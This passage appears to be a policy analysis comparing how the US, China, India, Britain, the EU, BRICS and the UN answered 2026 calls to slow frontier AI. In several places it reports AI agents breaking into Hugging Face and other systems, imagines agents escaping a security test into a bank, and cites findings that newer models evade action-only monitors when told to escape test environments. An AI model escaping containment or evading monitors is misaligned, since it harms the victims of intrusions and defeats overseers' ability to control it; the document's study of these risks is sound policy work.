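OpenAI, which had endorsed a slowdown, released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, concluded that the leading companies were trying to turn a short-lived technical advantage into permanent barriers. Liu Dian of Fudan University added that audits and safety tests cost newcomers proportionally more than established companies, so they would slow competitors more than leaders.

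The contracts are weaker evidence than they seem, because Anthropic needs chips to serve its customers as well as to train models, and a company that expects its rivals to keep racing would sign them even if it sincerely wanted everyone to slow down. Liu's point about costs holds for rules that apply to every developer, but a speed limit only at the frontier would hold back the leaders first.

The newspaper's criticism of the essay is stronger on China. Amodei supported continued controls on chip exports and stronger measures against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of someone else's better one. He also wanted China to accept limits on its pace. A Chinese official could reasonably read these requests together as a plan to keep the United States ahead, which is why the same proposal sounded different in Beijing. That reading doesn't make the danger less real,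 and the reporters accept that "legitimate safety concerns" deserve a global discussion.

Global Times presents China's open models as an alternative. They accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face in a spring 2026 report, and developers had made more than 113,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen series. This part of the Chinese answer matters most for India, whose applications-first policy relies on strong models that others give away. A developer cannot recall an open model once users have downloaded it, so an agreement to contain dangerous capabilities would probably have to restrict the release of the strongest ones. India could then lose free models even though it had trained no frontier model itself.

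### What Trump and Xi agreed in September

On Sunday 20 September, the day before the IT ministry's sources briefed reporters in New Delhi, Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York to prepare for Xi's state visit. The two sides discussed a channel for communicating about AI, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026). Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September.

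The visit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said there were "no specific new AI developments". But both governments then announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for notifying each other of incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the official Chinese list, includes these as its seventh item.

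The two official texts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ slightly. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with its next session "by November", and Chinese officials announced an "AI Dialogue" with a session "in November". Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence" for the same technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Xinhua did not use it.

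This is mostly a matter of taste, but it could cause practical problems. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were far from superintelligent in the usual sense, so an official who read the American text literally could decide that a similar break-in did not need reporting. The governments can avoid this by listing the kinds of incident they mean, as CERT-In did for Indian companies in 2022.

### What came of it by December

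On 10 November Bessent said that the two countries would use the dialogue to share methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted it to prevent misunderstandings between them. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that a week later the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

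The channel's usefulness depends on those details. Suppose that AI agents escape from an American company's security test and enter the payment system of a bank in Shanghai. To the bank, this would look like an attack by American intelligence. A prompt warning from Washington could stop Chinese officials from retaliating, but only if the company noticed the escape and quickly told its own government, and if somebody with authority answered the call in Beijing. Chinese officials would also have to believe the warning, even though a real attacker could send the same one. Regular contact before a crisis would make it easier to believe. The agreement would not require anyone to warn India if the agents entered a bank in Mumbai instead.

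Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broad agreement on safety management, but Bessent described a much narrower one the next day, so "minimum guardrails" may overstate what the leaders agreed.

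Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". These standards differ, because a drone that selects its own target has made a military decision, but few generals would call one drone strike a major action. By 28 November, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

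Meanwhile, the two countries kept competing over chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers can rent in overseas data centres. The restrictions could affect India directly, because its IT ministry wants providers in the national compute scheme to rent idle chips to foreign customers, and many of those chips are American. The providers may have to check who their customers are and who is behind them.

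No public report appears to confirm that the dialogue held its November session, although the governments may have counted the Shenzhen meeting as that session. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. In just over two months, they had produced a promise to talk, an unfinished warning system and an unexplained understanding about weapons, none of which slowed the development of any model.

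### What a verifiable agreement would change

The American, Chinese and Indian governments all declined to support a slowdown, but for different reasons. Trump said that slowing down would mean losing a race, Chinese officials and newspapers questioned the callers' motives, and IT ministry sources in New Delhi said the problem lay with models India does not build. If inspectors could check whether developers were keeping to an agreed pace, that would address some of these objections more than others.

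Verification addresses Trump's reason more directly than the others. If both countries agree to advance at a fraction *p* of full speed, but one secretly continues at full speed for *t* months before inspectors find out, the honest country loses (1 − *p*) × *t* months of its lead.

| Time before inspectors detect cheating | Lead lost at two-thirds of full speed | Lead lost at half speed | Lead lost at one-third of full speed |
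|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 month | 1.5 months | 2 months |
| 6 months | 2 months | 3 months | 4 months |
| 12 months | 4 months | 6 months | 8 months |

Inspection therefore has to be quick compared with the lead, though it can be imperfect. A country six months ahead could accept a half-speed agreement if inspectors would catch cheating within three months, but should refuse if they would take a year. The table's estimates are somewhat pessimistic, because a developer hiding a training run would probably work more slowly than one in the open. They are optimistic in another respect, because a lead of a few weeks may come to matter as much as a lead of a year does now if AI systems start to improve their successors very rapidly.

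With inspection that fast, someone who opposed a slowdown only for fear of losing to China would have little reason to refuse. But that fear may not be Trump's only reason. "Whoever wins AI, wins!" suggests that he wants the victory itself, and his objection to global rules in Shenzhen did not depend on whether China would obey them. If he would rather win than have both sides slow down, making cheating easy to detect will not change his mind.

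China objects to the terms of a slowdown, so verification alone would not satisfy it. If both countries moved at half speed, a Chinese developer that is six months of progress behind would need twelve months to reach the American leader's current level. The leader would keep its advantage even if both sides verifiably complied. A common ceiling on capability would be easier to defend in Beijing, since Chinese developers could eventually reach it too. If Chinese officials refused even that, it would be fair to conclude that they had objected to more than the motives of those calling for a slowdown. Accepting a ceiling would also require them to let inspectors into Chinese data centres, which may be harder for them than slowing down.

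The American and Chinese reasons conflict over chip controls. The controls lengthen the American lead and limit how fast a Chinese developer could cheat, so they make an agreement safer for the United States. But they are also the best evidence Chinese analysts have that safety is a pretext. Negotiators could offer to relax the controls in stages as inspections succeed, though each stage would require faster inspection to keep the risk to the United States the same.

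India's reason for declining a pause would give its IT ministry no grounds to oppose such an agreement, as long as the agreement bound only frontier developers. The ministry would still have to decide whether to admit inspectors to foreign companies' data centres in India and whether to accept limits on the open models Indian developers use. Trump's objection suggests that negotiators should offer him fast inspection, and China's suggests equal terms. India's ministry declined a pause without naming any terms it wanted, so negotiators could easily include India in an agreement but could also easily leave it out of the drafting.

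## How Britain, the EU and other governments answered, and where India stands among them

On 12 September 2026, the day Amodei published his plan for slowing frontier AI, BRICS leaders adopted a joint declaration in New Delhi under India's chairmanship. Most BRICS members, including India, train no frontier models, so the declaration shows what such governments wanted from AI just before the companies' warnings became a diplomatic issue.

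### The BRICS declaration

*BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the leaders recognised "immense opportunities" in AI for economic growth and sustainable development. Besides access, safety and cooperation, they promised training in digital skills, according to MK. They dealt with AI alongside digital public infrastructure (shared public systems such as India's Aadhaar identity numbers and UPI payments). IANS's *India shows way forward on multipolar digital economy at BRICS Summit* (2026) adds that they welcomed pilot projects and work on a common repository of such systems.

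MK complains that the leaders treated safety as one item in a list of good things and so missed the laboratories' warning. This is unfair as a complaint about Amodei's essay, because hardly anyone in the room can have read it. The Pioneer's *BRICS adopts New Delhi Declaration as Modi seeks stronger Global South role* (2026) reports that negotiators had settled the declaration's text before the leaders adopted it on the summit's opening day, and New Delhi is nine and a half hours ahead of New York.

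The complaint is fairer if it refers to the events of July. In May, BRICS foreign ministers met in New Delhi and issued a document in which they called AI a major opportunity for growth and sustainable development and asked for wider access to it, according to The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity* (2026). In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and more than a thousand employees of frontier companies asked governments to prepare for a slowdown. Negotiators had two months to respond, but they apparently changed little, and the leaders used much the same language in September.

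It is harder to tell what India wanted. BRICS works by consensus, so any member can block a declaration, and the hardest negotiations that week were over a war in West Asia that divided Iran and the United Arab Emirates. A clause on slowing frontier AI would also have needed the agreement of China, the only member whose companies train models close to the frontier. Two days later, China's foreign ministry called Amodei's argument fear-mongering. As chair, India might well have decided not to ask for such a clause even if it wanted one. But no report suggests that India proposed one, and it could have made the point in its own name.

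### Access before regulation

BRICS leaders had already agreed in a July 2025 statement, adopted in Rio de Janeiro, that global governance of AI should reduce potential risks and meet the needs of all countries, while respecting sovereignty and working under national rules and the UN Charter. The governments that endorsed India's AI Impact Summit declaration in February 2026 also paired respect for national sovereignty with international cooperation, according to Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

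Jiang Qingquan, an economist at Xiamen University of Technology, told China Daily (*BRICS pivotal in formulating AI rules*, 2026) that discussions of AI governance had fixated on security and neglected the development gap. In his view, the Rio statement obliges other countries to work out how everyone can get and use AI "before discussing its regulation".

Expanding access before writing rules makes sense for a speech service in a minority language, where the main harm is that people don't have it. It makes less sense for an agent that can search a network for weak passwords. Fraudsters get access to such an agent at the same time as farmers, so a government that postpones the rules until everyone has it will write them after the first wave of break-ins.

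The order may also be wrong on its own terms, because safeguards can help a country get access. The United States cut off foreign users that summer on security grounds, and its officials told India that "trusted partners" need not worry. A government has a better claim to be a trusted partner if it can show who uses a powerful model and how it would deal with misuse. Safeguards would not help a country that Washington distrusts for other reasons, such as Iran or Russia, so BRICS members have different interests even though they signed the same text.

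BRICS members had also taken a more practical step in July, when they signed an agreement in Bengaluru to cooperate on technical standards. China Daily describes it as their first joint attempt to influence international standards for AI. Safety rules depend on technical standards, which often cover test methods and data formats. For instance, two national agencies can't compare incidents involving AI agents unless they record the same facts about each one.

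India already has a way to spread a common form for reporting what an agent did, which model it ran on and what permissions it had. It has signed agreements on digital public infrastructure with 24 countries, and IANS reports that the aim is to cooperate on architecture and design principles as well as to export finished products. The form would fit easily into such agreements. It would cost very little, and nobody would have to take a view on the frontier race before adopting it.

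### Modi's call for an equal part in the rules

Prime Minister Narendra Modi opened the summit by complaining that developing countries feel global crises first but sit "in the back row of decision-making". He said governments are now setting the rules of the future in several fields, naming AI first, along with cyberspace, outer space and biotechnology. He wanted equal participation in defining those rules, so that the Global South (a loose term for developing countries) would turn from a "rule-taker" into a "rule-shaper", according to IANS's *Must strive to transform Global South from 'rule-taker to rule-shaper'* (2026).

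He suggested that BRICS draft ten proposals for reforming global governance and turn them into a roadmap by its next summit. BRICS would also train young diplomats from developing countries in negotiation and law. The training is sensible, though talks on AI would need engineers at least as much as lawyers. Diplomats who cannot tell whether a proposed inspection would detect a hidden training run have to rely on the advice of countries that can.

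The declaration supports him on the general point. It commits BRICS to "greater and more meaningful participation" of developing countries in global decisions and to a central role for the United Nations (BRICS, 2026), but neither commitment is specific to AI.

Hindustan Times' *PM Modi flags ‘weaponisation’ of technology, minerals at Brics outreach session* (2026) reports that on the second day Modi warned, in Hindi, that the "weaponisation of technology and critical minerals" could hold back shared progress. He said BRICS had therefore stressed inclusive adoption of technology. By weaponisation he probably meant governments using their control of supplies to put pressure on others. That would include both American export controls on chips and models and China's restrictions on rare earths, so the phrase was vague enough not to offend any government at the meeting.

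This fear is likely to affect how India sees any slowdown. If the United States and its companies decide which models are too dangerous to release, a safety measure and a cut-off look the same to Indian officials, since Indian users lose the model either way. Officials could tell them apart more easily if the criteria were public and India had helped write them. This practical argument for Modi's demand is stronger than an appeal to the general unfairness of the international order.

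### Britain's dependence on voluntary access

Britain has more direct influence over frontier AI than India does because Google DeepMind, though owned by an American company, has its headquarters in London. The best-known British response came from King Charles III. White wrote on 14 September that the King was about to bring together British officials and representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the chipmaker Nvidia to discuss the risks and agree principles for responsible development.

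A British monarch can persuade busy people to attend a meeting but does not make policy. Any principles agreed there would be voluntary for companies. Ministers do not appear to have publicly endorsed or rejected the slowdown.

The British government's main instrument is the AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous capabilities. Parliament has not required developers to submit their models, so the institute depends on their goodwill. When Anthropic decided to withhold Mythos 5.1, Britain could not compel it to reverse the decision. Britain could pass a law requiring tests before a model goes on sale there, but developers might then delay selling in Britain or not sell there at all.

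The institute still has access to other frontier models and continues to learn from them. It reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. Testers also told models to escape from weak simulated test environments while a monitor that could see only their actions watched them. Recent models evaded the monitor more often than earlier ones had. These results matter to anyone who planned to keep an agent safe by reading its log, including the companies in India that CERT-In has been advising to monitor their systems.

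India therefore has a stake in the British safety institute's access to closed models before release. India's own institute has a tiny budget and is unlikely to get such access, so for now it will rely on foreign testers' published results for much of what it knows about these models. When a developer refuses the British institute access, Indian officials lose information too. They could make this point to Anthropic, which wants Indian customers, without joining any call for a pause.

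### The EU's duties for the largest models

India can learn the most from the European Union's position, because the EU regulates frontier models closely even though companies elsewhere train nearly all of them. Paris-based Mistral is the main European developer of large general-purpose models, but its models are less capable than the leading American ones.

Under the AI Act, a developer whose model passes the threshold of 10^25 operations must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. It must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025 and apply to foreign companies that sell in the EU. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now demand documents, examine a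 model, order a company to withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion.

None of this limits how quickly a company may improve its models. The Act also applies to models that companies put on the European market, so a developer could keep its best system in-house and use it to build the next one, with little or no obligation under the Act. Amodei's proposed speed limit is aimed at that use. But the Act would help with another part of his plan, embedded evaluators, because a company that had them would already have much of the evidence the Commission can ask for.

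Many developers have signed the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. It gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, while CERT-In allows six hours. But India's rule is aimed mainly at organisations that notice an intrusion in their own systems. The European duty falls on the developer, which can change the model or warn every customer using it. In the imaginary case of the logistics agent in Pune, CERT-In would learn about one stolen database quickly, while the EU's method would be more likely to prevent the same model from copying another one. India could keep its six-hour rule and add reporting by developers.

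The Act may also bind an Indian developer before any Indian law does. Sarvam trained its larger model with roughly one-fourteenth of the computing power that the European threshold specifies. If the company tripled its training compute every year from February 2026, it would cross the threshold around the middle of 2028. It would then have to meet these duties to offer the model in Europe, even for free. It is unclear whether Sarvam can get enough chips to grow that fast.

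The EU does not appear to have taken a common position on the calls to slow down. Its leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November, two months after Amodei's essay, and much of it concerned how to catch up. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said Europe planned seven AI "gigafactories", or very large computing centres, for about €30 billion. She put the cost of technological sovereignty in general at €500 billion or more, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (November 2026). The seven centres would cost more than twenty times the total budget of the IndiaAI Mission.

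At the end of the month the EU's envoy for industrial AI warned that Europe would fall further behind without immediate action. The envoy's blueprint would raise Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15 per cent by 2030 and concentrate on sectors such as health, manufacturing and robotics, as EUbusiness reports in *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth, says EU's AI envoy* (November 2026). The focus on sectors resembles India's approach, which suggests that applications-first is an ordinary choice for a government that is behind in AI, and that it's compatible with strict duties for the leading companies.

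India could not simply copy the Act. American companies accept European rules because European customers pay well, but many Indian users pay little or nothing, so a company facing the same paperwork in India might leave. Most of the work is in the testing, however, and a developer that has already done it for the EU can send India the results at almost no extra cost. Requiring these existing documents is therefore probably the cheapest safety rule India could adopt.

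### The Paris Call

On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised to have outsiders test models "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026).

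The safety group's concern about testing is reasonable. If a company may decide when testing is appropriate, Anthropic could withhold its next model from Britain's institute without breaking its commitment. The alerts are more promising, because a company that has just lost control of an agent needs to reach potential victims within hours and may not know whom to contact. But while OpenAI is part of the arrangement, Google and another of the largest developers are not, so the alerts would not cover their agents.

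India would gain more from the alerts than most countries. Most of the companies in CERT-In's October warning had not noticed the agents in their systems, and with such alerts the developer would have told them. In return, India would have to share reports of its own serious incidents, many of which CERT-In already collects.

No Indian official appears to have announced that India had joined, commented on the text or said whether France had invited India. This is a little surprising, since Modi co-chaired the Paris AI summit with President Emmanuel Macron in February 2025. Officials may have disliked a text they had no part in drafting, they may have been waiting for their own consultation paper, due that week, or they may not have been asked to join. Joining would have been consistent with everything the IT ministry's sources told reporters in September, because the signatories did not promise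 to pause or slow anything.

### The UN Secretary-General's appeal

António Guterres went much further on 23 November, calling for countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026).

The deadline is ambitious even for this kind of appeal. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to do nearly all the work. The UN can build on the independent scientific panel on AI that the General Assembly created in 2025, but the panel assesses published evidence and has no power to enter laboratories. Granting that power would require the consent of the countries where the laboratories are, and Trump had told other leaders days earlier that he opposed global rules that might constrain AI.

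India's government does not appear to have responded publicly to the appeal. The appeal appears to offer much of what Modi had asked for in September, since every country has a vote in the General Assembly and India had just signed a text supporting the UN's central role. Oversight is the difficulty, because BRICS leaders had insisted in the Rio statement on national rules and respect for sovereignty, and giving inspectors access to a data centre in Visakhapatnam would limit both.

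India resolved a similar difficulty in 2008, when it agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect civilian reactors that India itself had listed, although it had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In return, supplier countries lifted restrictions about 30 years old on selling it nuclear fuel and technology. Indian negotiators could seek a similar deal on AI, opening listed data centres to inspectors in exchange for a firm assurance of access to chips and models.

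The comparison is weaker on verification. A power reactor is hard to hide and its use does not change, whereas the chips in a data centre can run a translation service one day and train a new model the next. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor what the chips were doing as well as where they were. Unlisted sites would also matter more. Few Indian sites could hold a frontier training run now, so this is a good time to agree on a list, before foreign companies finish the large ones.

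### Governments that gave no clear answer

Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Saudi Arabia do not appear to have responded publicly to the September calls. Brazil and the United Arab Emirates joined the BRICS declaration but seem to have said nothing of their own about a slowdown. Of the countries outside Europe that have no frontier developer, Canada responded most clearly, by signing the Paris Call.

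Some governments that have said nothing about Amodei's plan already have AI rules. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and sets safety duties for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, over a hundred times what Sarvam used. The threshold is meant for foreign models and later Korean ones, and legislators could debate it calmly because it did not yet affect any local company. The columnist Ajay Kumar wants India to do something similar, but with thresholds based on a model's capabilities, which the number of operations indicates only roughly. Japan took a lighter approach in 2025, with a law that promotes AI and relies on guidance instead of penalties.

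### India in comparison

The table covers governments and groups that answered the calls or took part in one of the joint texts.

| Government | Trains frontier models | View of a slowdown | Reason given | Binding rules in force | International oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Trump rejects it | China could win the race | State laws; federal limits on access to some models | Opposes global rules; has agreed to talks with China |
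| China | Close to the frontier | Foreign ministry criticised the calls | Confrontation harms AI governance | Security reviews of public AI services | Xi urges coordination with the United States |
| Britain | Google DeepMind, American-owned, is based in London | No clear public position | None | No law on frontier models; testing is voluntary | Runs a testing institute |
| European Union | Behind the frontier | No common position | None; leaders stress catching up | AI Act duties for the largest models | Enforces its own rules on foreign developers; France signed the Paris Call |
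| Canada | No | No separate position known | None | No federal law on frontier models | Signed the Paris Call |
| BRICS, jointly | Only China comes close | Did not address it | Access and development | None | Favours the UN, with respect for sovereignty |
| India | No | No reason to pause its own research; silent on others | It is not at the frontier | Incident reporting and platform rules; no AI law yet | Wants an equal part in making rules; no known reply to the UN |

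Like other governments without frontier laboratories, India gets its best models from abroad, worries about losing access to them, and is spending on computing capacity to depend a little less on others. None of these governments told its own developers to stop, and doing so would have been pointless. India's refusal to pause was therefore normal, but Indian officials were unusual in giving a reason, since most governments in the same position seem to have said nothing about it.

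India differs from Europe and South Korea mainly in whom its rules bind. Europe and South Korea have written duties for any company that develops a very large model, wherever the company is based. India's rules mostly bind the platforms and companies that use such models, and the topics Vaishnaw listed for the consultation paper were also mainly about use. South Korea does not build frontier models either, but its legislators took that as a reason to set a high threshold rather than to leave developers out.

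India also had an opportunity that Canada and South Korea lacked, because it chaired BRICS in the year this question became urgent. That opportunity is shrinking, because China takes over the chair in 2027 and will host the summit at which Modi wants the ten proposals to be ready. Any proposal on AI will therefore have to be acceptable to China, and India will have more influence over a first draft than over the final negotiations.

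To write that draft, the government would have to reconcile two statements made nine days apart. Modi said India should help make the rules for AI because developing countries suffer the consequences of decisions they did not make. IT ministry sources then said the problem arises with frontier models, which India does not build. India has no claim to shape the rules if only countries that build such models need a view on them. Modi argued that being affected is enough, and if so, the ministry needs to decide which rules it wants for models trained in California and Hangzhou.
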